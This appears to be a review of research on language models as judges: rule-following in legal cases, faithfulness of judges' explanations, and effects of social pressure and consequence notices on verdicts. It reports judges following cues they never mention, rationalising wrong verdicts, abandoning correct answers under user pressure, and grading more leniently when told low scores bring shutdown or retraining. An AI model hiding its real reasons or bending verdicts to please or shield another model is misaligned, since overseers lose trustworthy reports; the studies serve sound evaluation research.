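Models don't seem to read rules literally by default. Psychologists and legal scholars test people with cases where a rule's text and purpose diverge. For example, a rule forbids shoes to keep the floor clean, and someone walks in wearing brand-new shoes. People give weight to both text and purpose. According to *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), earlier experiments of this kind found very high correlations between models' judgements and people's. The models' answers varied less than people's, so asking one model many times won't show the range of opinions in a group of people.

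### Models as appeal judges

Legal scholars draw a similar contrast between formalism and realism. A formalist judge applies only the law. Legal realists argue that actual judges are also swayed by sympathy, politics or their sense of justice.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal that an earlier experiment had put to 31 US federal judges. A court had convicted a military commander of aiding and abetting war crimes committed by an army he supported. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that his support was "specifically directed" at the crimes. Half the participants received a precedent that required such proof, which pointed towards overturning the conviction, and half received one that did not require it. The description of the defendant also varied. In one version he expressed deep regret and worked for reconciliation after the war,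 and in the other he publicly ridiculed the tribunal.

The defendant's character was legally irrelevant to the appeal, but it influenced the federal judges, who tended to discount the precedent. Law students followed the precedent more closely. GPT-4o behaved like the students, and Posner and Saran found similar results with many other models.

Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a human judge, including by explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and they edited, the model mentioned the sympathetic facts and then dismissed them as legally irrelevant. So GPT-4o followed the supplied precedent but set aside a supplied instruction in favour of a general principle about how judges ought to decide. That principle may also explain why it followed the precedent. Posner and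 Saran suggest that training may have built in respect for the rule of law, or that the model may have adopted judges' own "official story" that they follow the law and don't make it.

In a later experiment, reported in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave a newer model, GPT-5, a more ordinary case. They asked it which state's law should govern a car accident. The injured passenger had suffered $750,000 in non-economic damages, such as pain and suffering. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska had no cap. A court in Wyoming had to follow a firm rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A court in South Dakota used a looser standard, applying the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the materials indicated was the one where both parties lived. Posner and Saran varied the court, the place of the accident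 and which party seemed more deserving, producing eight versions of the case.

GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, including in the four of the eight versions where the law went against the more sympathetic party. The 61 federal judges in the original experiment reached the legally correct result 52% of the time, about the same as chance.

Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. The newest reasoning models complied most, and only older models without reasoning did slightly worse than the human judges. This counts against the claim that more capable judges stray further from what they are given, although it can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of being a newer model.

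The 52% figure may make the human judges look more lawless than they were, because the South Dakota standard leaves room for discretion and a judge who chose the other state could have had a defensible reason. The models' perfect scores come from versions of a single dispute. The experiment also didn't test whether the models would apply law that conflicted with their stored knowledge. Wyoming and South Dakota really do use these approaches, so a model could have reached the same result by relying on what it already knew.

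GPT-5 followed a rule that came with the case, though its behaviour might look like abstraction because it let that general rule outweigh details about the people involved. Abstraction makes a verdict unfaithful when the judge uses a rule the task didn't supply, or applies a supplied rule but ignores a supplied exception.

In a 2026 lecture, Posner questioned whether formalism makes for good judging. He pointed out that law students also apply the law rigidly and asked whether anyone would want them to be judges, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* For a model that grades transcripts against a company's rubric, though, rigidity is mostly an advantage.

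### Deciding from past cases

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025; first posted in 2023) describes a method that gives the judge past decisions instead of a rule. A program finds past cases that resemble the new one. The judge marks each as a precedent or as too different to apply, and the verdict follows from the decisions in the precedents.

Chen and Zhang compared precedents with written guidelines on two tasks, deciding whether to keep or remove Reddit comments and rating how toxic social media posts were. They measured accuracy against the standards of three Reddit communities and two demographic groups. Precedents improved language-model judges' accuracy by 20.8 to 32.9 percentage points in four of the five groups. Human judges improved by 16.0 to 23.3 points.

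A community's past decisions contain information about its taste that its written rules leave out, so these gains don't show that the judges had been disregarding the guidelines. It is more telling that the four groups improved significantly only when the chosen precedents settled the verdict, and not when the decision-maker could look at them and then decide freely. Binding precedents work partly by giving the judge less opportunity to override them. The experiment used older models and didn't compare weaker and stronger ones.

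A recent study from the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods and the University of Zurich does compare models. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026), in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, asked models to predict how the European Court of Human Rights had decided 13 cases on freedom of assembly. The models received a short statement of the facts and, depending on the condition, some legal doctrine:

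- an outline of the Court's four-stage test;
- relevant passages from the Court's own guide to its case law;
- material from a graph that links legal concepts, questions and precedents;
- both the passages and the graph material, in separate sections;
- both, merged into a single plan of the questions to answer and the precedents to consider.

The table shows how often each model's verdict matched the Court's, in per cent. "Low" and "high" are levels of reasoning effort.

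| Model | Facts only | Outline | Passages | Graph | Both, separate | Both, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.9 | 76.9 | 100 | 92.3 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.1 | 77.0 | 100 | 87.2 | 100 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.2 | 84.7 | 100 | 92.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 92.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5, low | 76.9 | 61.5 | 61.5 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 100 |
| GPT-5, high | 84.7 | 92.4 | 53.9 | 84.6 | 76.9 | 100 |
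| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5 | 39.3 | 46.1 | 69.2 | 69.2 | 84.6 |

The outline made no significant difference on average, while the merged plan raised accuracy by almost 23 points. Only the results for passages could support the claim that more capable models set aside the precedents they are given. With passages, GPT-4o, an older model, rose from 76.9% to 100%, but GPT-5 with high reasoning effort fell from 84.7% to 53.9%. GPT-5 with low effort also fell, and Gemini 3 Pro gained less than 8 points.

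That conclusion would be premature. There were only 13 cases, so GPT-5's fall of 31 points amounts to about four of them. The passages did not lower Claude Sonnet 4.5's score, which was perfect with and without them. Accuracy here means agreement with the Court, so a model could follow a passage closely and still get the outcome wrong. GPT-5 may have applied a strict test from the guide to a thin summary of the facts, while the Court had the full record. When the doctrine came as a merged plan, GPT-5 matched the Court every time at both levels of effort, which is evidence against a general unwillingness to be guided by precedent. However, GPT-5 had written those plans itself, so they may have suited it especially well.

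Engel and colleagues chose cases that the Court decided after the training data of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 ended, but the newer models may have seen the decisions during training. That would help to explain Claude's perfect score from the facts alone, but not why GPT-5 got worse when it received more material. The older models' perfect scores may also overstate their ability. The guide is a 2025 edition, and the Court had apparently decided the test cases by then, so some passages could describe the decisions that the models had to predict.

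Engel and colleagues also found that passages helped less when a model's legal reasoning was strong, and could even reduce accuracy. They suggest that retrieved doctrine compensates for weak reasoning. If so, a model that reasons well would gain less because it needs less help, even if it gave the precedents just as much weight.

### Where the studies disagree about stronger models

In the choice-of-law case, newer reasoning models followed the supplied law more closely than older models did. On safety policies, Alloula and colleagues found no link between a judge's accuracy and how readily it adopted a new definition. On the Strasbourg cases, GPT-5 did worse when given precedents in one format but performed perfectly when given them in another.

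The same model can also appear to follow the material it is given in one study and resist it in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least steerable judges of safety, but its Strasbourg verdicts matched the Court's under every form of retrieved doctrine. GPT-5 always followed the law in the car accident case, but became less accurate when it was given passages from the Court's guide. If strong models generally preferred their own principles, or generally preferred rules, the results would have been more consistent.

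Differences in what the supplied standard conflicts with explain more of the results. Most judges readily applied the ball-sports rule to harmless texts, where training had given them no competing view. The choice-of-law rules agreed with what a model already knew about the law and conflicted only with sympathy. The altered safety policies contradicted boundaries that developers had deliberately trained in, and judges changed their judgments much less than they should have. The swapped-reference study found something similar for single facts, where judges resisted a false reference more when it concerned someone famous.

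The evidence on precedents supports this account less clearly, because neither study of past cases was designed to contradict the models' prior beliefs. The legal experiments have the same limitation, since Posner and Saran's models had to disregard sympathy, which they had also learned to disregard from legal training data. A harder test would supply a binding rule that the model judges unjust or mistaken, but none of these studies gave such a rule to smaller and larger models of the same family.

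## Studies of whether a judge's explanation matches its reasons

Some of the evidence for overrides comes from judges' explanations of their verdicts, such as GPT-4o's comment that the reference was wrong about Mowgli's enemy. This evidence is only as reliable as the explanations, which often leave out things that demonstrably affected the verdict and can give coherent reasons for a wrong one. Among language models in general, very small ones give the worst explanations, but studies disagree about whether explanations keep improving as models grow beyond a moderate size.

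### Three ways to test an explanation

Researchers can't look up a model's real reasons to check its explanation against them, so they change the input and see how the model responds. The three main designs can be illustrated with the loan case, in which a judge passed an assistant that had misquoted a fee, explaining that the assistant was "generally honest".

A cue test adds to the judge's input a detail that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as a note that the conversation took place in 2025. If the verdict changes and the explanation doesn't mention the date, the explanation is unfaithful because it left out something that affected the verdict. The test can't confirm that an explanation is faithful, because if the date has no effect, the researcher still doesn't know what determined the verdict.

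A counterfactual test changes a factor that might affect the verdict. If the judge's explanation lists the assistant's good record as a reason, the researcher gives the assistant a bad record and runs the judge again. The verdict should change, or at least become less favourable. The researcher can also change part of the case first and, if the verdict changes, check whether the explanation mentions that part.

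In a prediction test, an observer sees the judge's verdict and predicts what the judge will decide in a similar case, once without the judge's explanation and once with it. If the explanation describes the judge's real criteria, it should improve the prediction.

### Cues that judges follow but don't mention

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Ghahroodi and colleagues (2026) ran cue tests on six judges. Each judge compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions (from the ELI5 dataset) and 100 pairs of short creative texts (from LitBench). Below each pair, the experimenters added an invented line about each text, for example that one dated from 2025 and the other from 1950. They then swapped the two lines and changed nothing else. The judge gave its choice, followed by a brief reason.

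The effect of a cue is a difference between two rates:

shift = how often the judge picks the first text when it has the "2025" label − how often it picks the first text when it has the "1950" label

In the table, the first number in each cell is the shift in percentage points, and the second is the percentage of explanations that mentioned the cue.

| Judge | 2025 over 1950, factual | 2025 over 1950, creative | "Educated" over "uneducated" author, factual | "Educated" over "uneducated" author, creative |
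|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 / 0 | 16 / 0 | 14 / 2.5 | 8 / 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 / 0 | 9 / 1 | 14 / 3.5 | 19 / 3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 37 / 0 | 71 / 0 | 32 / 3 | 65 / 1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 / 0 | 14 / 0 | 36 / 7 | 46 / 5.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 / 46 | 31 / 0 | 36 / 58 | 35 / 6.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 / 57 | 29 / 5 | 51 / 76 | 74 / 13 |

Every judge favoured the newer text and the educated author, but the explanations from four of the six almost never mentioned these cues. Gemma's and Qwen's explanations often mentioned them on factual questions, but this didn't make the two judges less biased. On creative texts, their explanations mostly left the cues out. Labelling one text as human-written and the other as machine-written shifted verdicts towards the text labelled human-written by 6 to 45 points, and at most 2% of any judge's explanations mentioned that label.

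Labels for the author's gender and ethnicity had little effect, with shifts of at most 8 points and no consistent direction. With only 100 pairs, shifts that small could easily be noise. Ethnicity still came up in 46% of Qwen's explanations on factual questions, so the mention of a factor in an explanation doesn't prove that it influenced the verdict.

Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that proprietary judges hide their biases more than open-weight ones do. But Llama, an open-weight judge, mentioned the cues almost as rarely as the proprietary judges did, so two models account for the difference. The results are also weak evidence about capability, because the six judges don't form a series of sizes. Qwen, the largest open-weight judge, had the biggest education bias, while GPT-4o had one of the smallest.

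Some of these shifts may be reasonable. A factual answer from 1950 is more likely to be out of date, so a sensible judge would give the label a little weight. That would justify the verdict, but it would not justify failing to mention the label. The omission is partly excusable, because the prompt asked for a brief reason and told the judge to consider correctness and clarity, which left little room for anything else.

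The two numbers also have limits. The shift is a net figure, so if swapping the labels moves 40 of 100 verdicts towards the newer text and 10 away from it, the shift is 30 points even though 50 verdicts changed. The rate of mentions covers all explanations, including those for verdicts that the cue didn't change, so it doesn't show how often Gemma mentioned the date when the date affected the verdict.

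### Fixing the evidence before the score

Tapwal and colleagues tested five small judges, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and proposed a remedy. Each judge compared two summaries of a document. In most of the experiments one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither deserved to win. Two people checked 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties. The judges saw the pairs under five conditions:

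- Blind: no labels.
- Truth: one summary labelled as a language model's work and the other as the work of an older summarising program.
- Flip: the same labels, swapped.
- Placebo: official-looking badges that carry no information.
- Reveal-after: the swapped labels first, then the original ones.

With an ordinary prompt and no labels, the judges split almost evenly between the two summaries and never declared a tie, although the prompt allowed one. Under the Truth condition, three judges chose the summary with the language-model label all 1,000 times, and the other two chose it 860 and 750 times.

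The Flip condition makes this result harder to interpret. If the judges were following the label, swapping the labels should have reversed their preference, but all five still chose the same summary at least 750 times out of 1,000. The paper describes this in one place as resistance to a misleading label and in another as giving in to it. Labels clearly affected the verdicts, but the experiment doesn't show that the judges favoured language models as such.

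The labels also affected the explanations when the verdict stayed the same. About 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations used wording that leaned towards the label, as did 25% to 35% of Llama-3.1-8B's. For the other three judges, the figure was 10% or less. A judge may therefore give the same verdict twice with apparently different reasons.

The remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, changes the order in which the judge works:

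1. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and quotes a passage to support each note. It gives no verdict yet.
2. The notes are now fixed. The judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes.
3. The judge adds up the scores, and the total decides the verdict. Its justification has to refer to the notes.

Because the judge records its evidence first, it can't choose evidence afterwards to suit a verdict. Under this procedure, the labels made almost no difference. Without labels, the judges declared ties in 82% to 94% of cases, and each judge's tie rate stayed within 1.5 percentage points of that baseline under the Truth, Flip and Placebo conditions. In the Reveal-after condition, the judges changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts when the labels changed, compared with 76% to 85% under the ordinary prompt.

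Giving the judge a list of criteria without fixing the notes did not stop redundant text from influencing its verdicts, and sometimes increased the effect. When the experimenters padded one summary with redundant text, 4% to 11% of verdicts shifted towards that summary under the ordinary prompt, and 9% to 14% did with the list of criteria. With fixed notes, 2% or less shifted.

The high rate of ties is a reason for caution. A tie was usually the right answer for these pairs, but a judge that always declared a tie would also have passed the tests with labels. The results therefore don't show whether a judge using this method can still pick the better summary when there is one. The labels also stay in the prompt while the judge writes its notes, so they could bias the notes. Since Xu's judges sometimes ruled against evidence they had just listed, the notes alone probably wouldn't be enough.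 Making the verdict a sum of scores leaves the judge less freedom to overrule its notes.

### Coherent reasons for wrong verdicts

A judge's explanation can also be good in one respect and poor in another. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had people compare 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages and write their reasons. Twelve judges did the same, giving their reasons before each verdict. A separate language model then estimated whether one text supported or contradicted another, which gave several measures of the explanations' quality. Consistency is how often the explanation supports the judge's own verdict. Coverage is how far it includes the human's reasons, and contradiction is how far it conflicts with them. The table gives these three measures as percentages for eight of the judges.

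| Judge | Consistency | Coverage | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.9 | 36.4 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5 | 77.9 | 30.8 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.2 | 32.6 | 6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 73.7 | 25.4 | 8.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.9 | 39.3 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.8 | 29.7 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.3 | 22.5 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.1 | 25.1 | 8.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations were the most consistent of the twelve judges', but they also contradicted the human reasons most. Claude Sonnet 4 covered the most human reasons but ranked eighth for consistency. Which judge explains itself best therefore depends on the measure. In the two model families tested at two sizes, the larger judge was more consistent, by 6.5 points for Qwen2.5 and 13.6 for Llama-3.1.

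In a further check, people read 390 of the judges' explanations without seeing the responses and tried to work out which verdict each one supported. A verdict counted as wrong if it disagreed with the human annotator, and each pair had only one annotator. When the judge's verdict was wrong, readers identified that verdict from 87% of the explanations and the right one from 2%. The explanations therefore usually fitted the verdict even when it was wrong. This consistency doesn't show that they were faithful, because a rationalisation would also fit the verdict. None of these measures can detect a rationalisation, because none of them tests what produced the verdict.

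Asking the judge for reasons didn't reliably improve its verdicts either. It raised average agreement with people by 1.4 points on a 100-point scale when the judge assessed all five criteria in one prompt, but lowered it by 1.5 points when each criterion had its own prompt.

### Changing the case and checking the explanation

Counterfactual tests get closer to showing what produced an answer. In the largest study so far, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) asked models common-sense questions, inserted a random adjective or adverb into each question, and asked again. If the answer changed, the new word had mattered, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

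In one item, a man is sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building, and the model has to say whether the man is outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B was almost certain that the text didn't settle this. When the word "greyish" was added before "building", the model put the probability that he was outdoors at 93.8%. It explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and didn't mention "greyish". A human reader would find that explanation sensible, so the test has to be based on the model's behaviour, not on how plausible its explanation sounds.

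An earlier version of the test counted only how often explanations mentioned the words that mattered. A model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question every time. Siegel and colleagues therefore also count mentions of words that made no difference. They ask for explanations of several lengths and combine the results into one score. For a single length, the score comes to:

score = (1 + share of words that mattered and got a mention − share of words that didn't matter and got a mention) ÷ 2

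A model that mentions 60% of the words that mattered and 20% of those that didn't would score (1 + 0.6 − 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.7. A model that mentions every word would score (1 + 1 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0.5, the same as one that mentions words at random.

The study covered 75 models from 13 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and also applied the score to some proprietary models. Larger models gave more faithful explanations than smaller ones in the same family, and every measure of faithfulness rose with accuracy on the questions. Siegel and colleagues warn that these conditions make it easy to be honest. A good model's real reasons for its answer to a common-sense question are usually ones that people approve of, so its explanation can be both faithful and plausible. A model whose reasons people would object to might explain itself less faithfully.

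*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has the model choose how to rewrite an input so that its own answer will change, then tests whether the answer does change. Faithfulness rose by an average of 11.9 points with each doubling of model size. In a second analysis, the odds of success roughly doubled with each doubling of size, so a model twice as large as one that succeeded half the time would be expected to succeed about two thirds of the time. Both figures are averages over results that share datasets and model families, so they describe a trend but don't prove that size caused it.

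### Predicting a model from its explanation

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a prediction test on 18 models. Most of the tasks resemble judging, since the model reads a description of a person and gives a verdict, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to leave. Five models acted as observers. They saw one verdict and predicted the verdict on a second real case that differed in one or two features. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

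gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

For Qwen 3 32B, the observers' accuracy rose from 71.2% to 81.4%. This gain of about 10.3 points is 36% of the 28.8 points possible.

| Family, smallest to largest | Gain |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B) | 11.0%, 15.8%, 24.2%, 29.2%, 33.9%, 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 (1B, 4B, 12B, 27B) | 17.5%, 36.5%, 33.7%, 34.9% |
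| GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2 | 32.8%, 34.3%, 34.7% |
| Claude 4.5 (Haiku, Sonnet, Opus) | 26.8%, 33.8%, 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 (Flash, Pro) | 30.8%, 28.4% |

The smallest models did worst. Qwen kept improving up to 32 billion parameters, but Gemma levelled off at 4 billion, and the largest Claude and Gemini models each did worse than a smaller model from their own family. More reasoning before the answer helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly and made no clear difference to GPT-5.2.

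Any sensible explanation of an answer might help an observer, so a positive gain doesn't prove that a model is reporting its own reasons. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points. For the Qwen models, it fell from 34.2% to 31.2%. A model's own explanations do seem to contain some information about the model that an outsider lacks, but most of the gain came from information that another model could supply.

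Some results were also much worse than the average suggests. On moral dilemmas the gain was only 6%, compared with 43% on diabetes cases, and Gemma 3 12B's explanations made the observers' predictions worse. In one dilemma, four men would die if a car continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

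GPT-5.2's explanation cited a general principle, but its second answer shows that the principle hadn't decided the case. Similarly, a judge that writes "the assistant is generally honest" may not have decided by that rule, so counting such phrases can't establish that a judge reasons by abstraction.

### Why the studies disagree about size

Anthropic found in 2023 that larger models' written reasoning was less faithful on most tasks. That finding concerns what Siegel and colleagues call causal faithfulness, which is whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. It does not necessarily contradict the two more recent studies, which measure explanatory faithfulness, or whether the explanation accurately describes how the model decides.

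A strong judge in the loan case could easily write an accurate explanation that its verdict doesn't depend on. Suppose it immediately detects that 1% isn't 3%, then writes that the two figures differ. Deleting that sentence wouldn't change the verdict, so the sentence fails the causal test. But changing the agreement's fee to 1% would change the verdict, as a reader would expect from the explanation.

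In the discussion under *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, one of the researchers likewise said that the results show less positive evidence of faithfulness in larger models, but don't clearly show that faithfulness falls with size. On sufficiently hard addition problems, even the largest models tested didn't become less faithful.

The two recent studies differ less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that small open-weight models improve as they grow, and they disagree mainly about larger models. Their tests also differ. An explanation has to include the word that mattered to do well on Siegel and colleagues' test, but to help Mayne and colleagues' observers, it has to show how the model weighs several features against each other. "I considered the patient's age and chest pain" includes both factors, but an observer can't learn from it what happens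 when they point in opposite directions. Larger models could keep getting better at the first task while making little progress on the second.

If the improvement carries over to judging, a larger judge that sets evidence aside should be more likely to say so. Nobody has tested this properly. The cue tests on judges used either models from a mix of developers or models of nearly the same size. *PRIMEAPE* includes model families with several sizes but doesn't test what produced the verdicts.

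### Whether cue tests still work on strong models

A cue test measures how often a model admits following a hint, so it counts only the questions where the model followed it. A model that ignores a hint isn't at fault for not mentioning it. Suppose a weak model follows a misleading hint on 300 of 1,000 questions and admits it on 90 of them. Its admission rate is 30%, give or take about 5 percentage points. If a stronger model follows the hint on only 10 questions and admits it on 3, its rate is also 30%, but the margin of error is nearly 30 points. If the stronger model never follows the hint, its admission rate can't be calculated.

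Anthropic ran into this problem with its hint tests, which insert lines such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)" into multiple-choice questions. It reported that Claude Opus 4 used the hints much less than earlier models. By the time of Claude Sonnet 4.5, it said it had no workable test of whether reasoning was faithful. Mayne and colleagues call this the "vanishing signal problem" and cite it as the reason for their prediction test, which doesn't depend on the model making a detectable mistake.

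Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied in July 2026 that the signal hadn't vanished. It tested thirty models, including ten Claude models, with six kinds of hint. All the models still followed hints some of the time, though much less often when the hint was wrong. Wrong hints affected Sonnet 4.5 most when they looked like leaked code from the program that would grade the answer. A small square that had marked the right option in ten earlier examples led it to the wrong answer on 24% of questions, while a user's suggestion had almost no effect. Tests that use only one kind of hint could therefore miss most of the problem.

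All thirty models were also more open about following a wrong hint than a right one, with a typical gap of about 34 points. Part of that gap is an artefact, because the test uses a right hint only on questions the model first got wrong. A model sometimes gets such a question right on a second attempt without needing the hint. When Redwood Research removed the questions where this happened, the gap fell to about 19 points but remained for every model.

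GPT-5 was fairly faithful, but the later GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most of the other models and rarely mentioned them, so newer models don't always seem to be more open. The comparison isn't exact, because researchers can see only a summary of the GPT models' reasoning, which may omit a hint that the full reasoning mentioned.

The scores also depend on which model does the scoring. Redwood Research used Claude Opus 4.8 to decide whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. When Redwood gave the same DeepSeek-R1 transcripts to the much older Claude 3 Opus, that model rated far fewer of them as faithful, and its result was close to the figure Anthropic originally published. Without correct labels for the transcripts, there is no way to tell which judge was right.

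## Experiments that vary social pressure and the amount of reasoning

Explanations often leave out what produced a verdict, so asking a judge why it set evidence aside may not reveal the cause. Varying a suspected cause and checking whether the verdicts change is more informative. Researchers have done this for sycophancy and the amount of reasoning, though not to test whether more capable judges set aside the evidence they are given. Social pressure shifts verdicts, but most recent experiments don't find that stronger models give in to it more. Reasoning before the verdict usually makes a judge more accurate. Longer reasoning makes results worse in some tasks, but the clearest examples don't involve judging.

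### Overriding evidence with nobody to please

A verdict can be sycophantic only if somebody appears to want it. In the loan case, that could be a developer whose prompt hints that they hope for a clean result. If the judge still passes the assistant when the hint is removed, sycophancy toward the developer can't be the reason.

In the swapped-reference study, GPT-4o often rejected answers that matched a false reference, even though the only preference stated in the prompt was that it grade against that reference. Sycophancy would have led it to accept those answers.

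A testable version of the agreeableness hypothesis predicts that verdicts will shift when the prompt indicates what someone wants. A broader version is that training makes models agreeable in general, and so lenient even when nobody has asked for leniency. That may be true, but it fits almost any lenient verdict and doesn't explain harsh ones like GPT-4o's.

Models can also adopt a supplied claim for reasons other than sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compares 13 versions of open models, from base models, which have only learned to predict text, to finished assistants. Every base model tended to adopt a claim in its prompt. The tendency to drop a stated answer because the user objected was largely absent from base models but present in every version with further training. The two behaviours therefore seem to have different origins, and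 only the second looks much like an attempt to please the user.

### Telling the judge what its verdict will do

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, told judges what would happen to the model they were judging. The 1,520 responses never changed. They ranged from sound safety advice to openly harmful text, and three judges labelled each one "safe" or "unsafe" under four prompts. The baseline prompt mentioned no consequences. The others added that models with low scores would be retrained, that models with low scores would be shut down permanently, or that models with high scores would be deployed to millions of users. The main measure is:

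shift = percentage judged unsafe with the added notice − percentage judged unsafe without it

A negative shift means the judge became more lenient. In the paper's headline result, a DeepSeek-R1 model with 32 billion parameters labelled as unsafe 33.1% of the subtly harmful responses from one benchmark under the baseline prompt, but only 23.3% after the notice about deployment. Gupta and colleagues had expected the notice to make judges stricter, since an unsafe model would reach millions of people.

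They report average shifts of −2.2 to −3.5 points across two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard. Their detailed results give smaller averages because two of the three judges hardly became more lenient on WildGuard. The table averages those results over the three notices and four types of response.

| Judge | Parameters | HarmBench | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 32 billion | −2.9 | −0.2 |
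| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | −2.7 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | −2.4 | −1.6 |

The effect doesn't clearly grow with size. The largest judge shifted least on HarmBench and most on WildGuard, and the three judges also differ in developer and in whether they reason before answering.

This may not be sycophancy, because nothing in the notices indicated that anyone wanted a lenient verdict. The judges may have been reluctant to harm the other model or to give any verdict with serious consequences. They may also have reacted to the notice itself, which began with the words "IMPORTANT CONTEXT". The experiment didn't include a harmless notice of the same length, which would have tested this. A keyword search found no mention of the consequences in the DeepSeek-R1 judge's reasoning, which fits the earlier finding that judges often follow cues they don't mention.

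### Adding an apology to a harmful response

Judges can also respond to wording that merely tends to accompany a good answer. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) added the sentence "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" to the start of responses and left the rest unchanged. A response could then contain an apology and a refusal, followed by ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real.

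They ran two tests on eleven judges. In the first, the judge compared a response with an apologetic copy of it and should have declared a tie. The score is how often the copy won minus how often the original won. In the second, which is closer to ordinary use, the judge compared responses from two different models, and they measured how much an apology raised one model's win rate. Both measures are in percentage points.

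| Judges (smaller → larger) | Copy preferred to original | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B → 70B | 48 → 66 | 12 → 6 |
| Command R → Command R Plus | −49 → −2 | −8 → 1 |
| Mistral 8x7B → Mistral Large | 40 → 39 | 5 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku → Claude 3 Sonnet | 67 → 46 | 10 → 4 |
| GPT-4o mini → GPT-4o | 76 → 83 | 12 → 13 |

The eleventh judge, GPT-4 Turbo, had the strongest preference for apologies, at 97 points in the first test and 15 in the second. A judge's size had no consistent effect in the first test. In the second, the apology had less effect on the larger judge in four of the five families. Larger judges also agreed more with human annotators in most families. But the larger Llama, Command R and Mistral judges changed their preferences more than the smaller ones did when Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant swapped the order of the two responses.

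The effect of apologies isn't sycophancy in the sense used here, because an apology doesn't tell the judge what anyone wants. Models often apologise when they refuse harmful requests, and the judges seem to have learned to associate apologies with safe responses. The mistake resembles relying on "the assistant is generally honest", because the judge gives more weight to what is usually true of safe responses than to what this response contains. In the more realistic test, the effect mostly shrank as judges got larger, whereas it should have grown if stronger judges relied more on such generalisations.

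*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found a similar trend for other superficial features. Swapping the order of two responses changed 32% of verdicts by the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and 12% to 15% of those by the stronger MiniMax models. Harmless padding also swayed the stronger judges much less. This comparison used only eight judges and one dataset.

### Challenging a judge's answer

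Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, separated the effect of an argument from the effect of a user making it. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions with written reasoning. Each model then received another model's reasoning for a different answer, either as the user's reply or side by side with its own reasoning, to judge between the two. The table shows how often, in per cent, each model gave up a correct answer.

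| Model | User's rebuttal | Side by side | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.5 | 56.1 | 10.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.8 | 16.3 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5 | 13.4 | 10.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.7 | 35.5 | 31.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.6 | 25.7 | 23.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.3 | 43.4 | 36.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5 | 22.3 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8 | 35.7 | −8.9 |

Seven of the eight models gave in more often to a user. The last column is the better measure of sycophancy, since a model can also give up a right answer because it can't see what is wrong with the argument. The smallest and largest GPT-4.1 models have almost the same difference, although the smallest gave up far more right answers in both conditions. Maverick, the larger of the two Llama 4 models, has a smaller difference than Scout.

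The models abandoned correct answers more often after a confident assertion than after a reasoned rebuttal. When the user wrote only "The answer should be C", they abandoned 75.7% of their correct answers on average, compared with 45.2% after a full rebuttal. GPT-4.1 abandoned 46.6%, and GPT-4.1 nano abandoned 88.3%.

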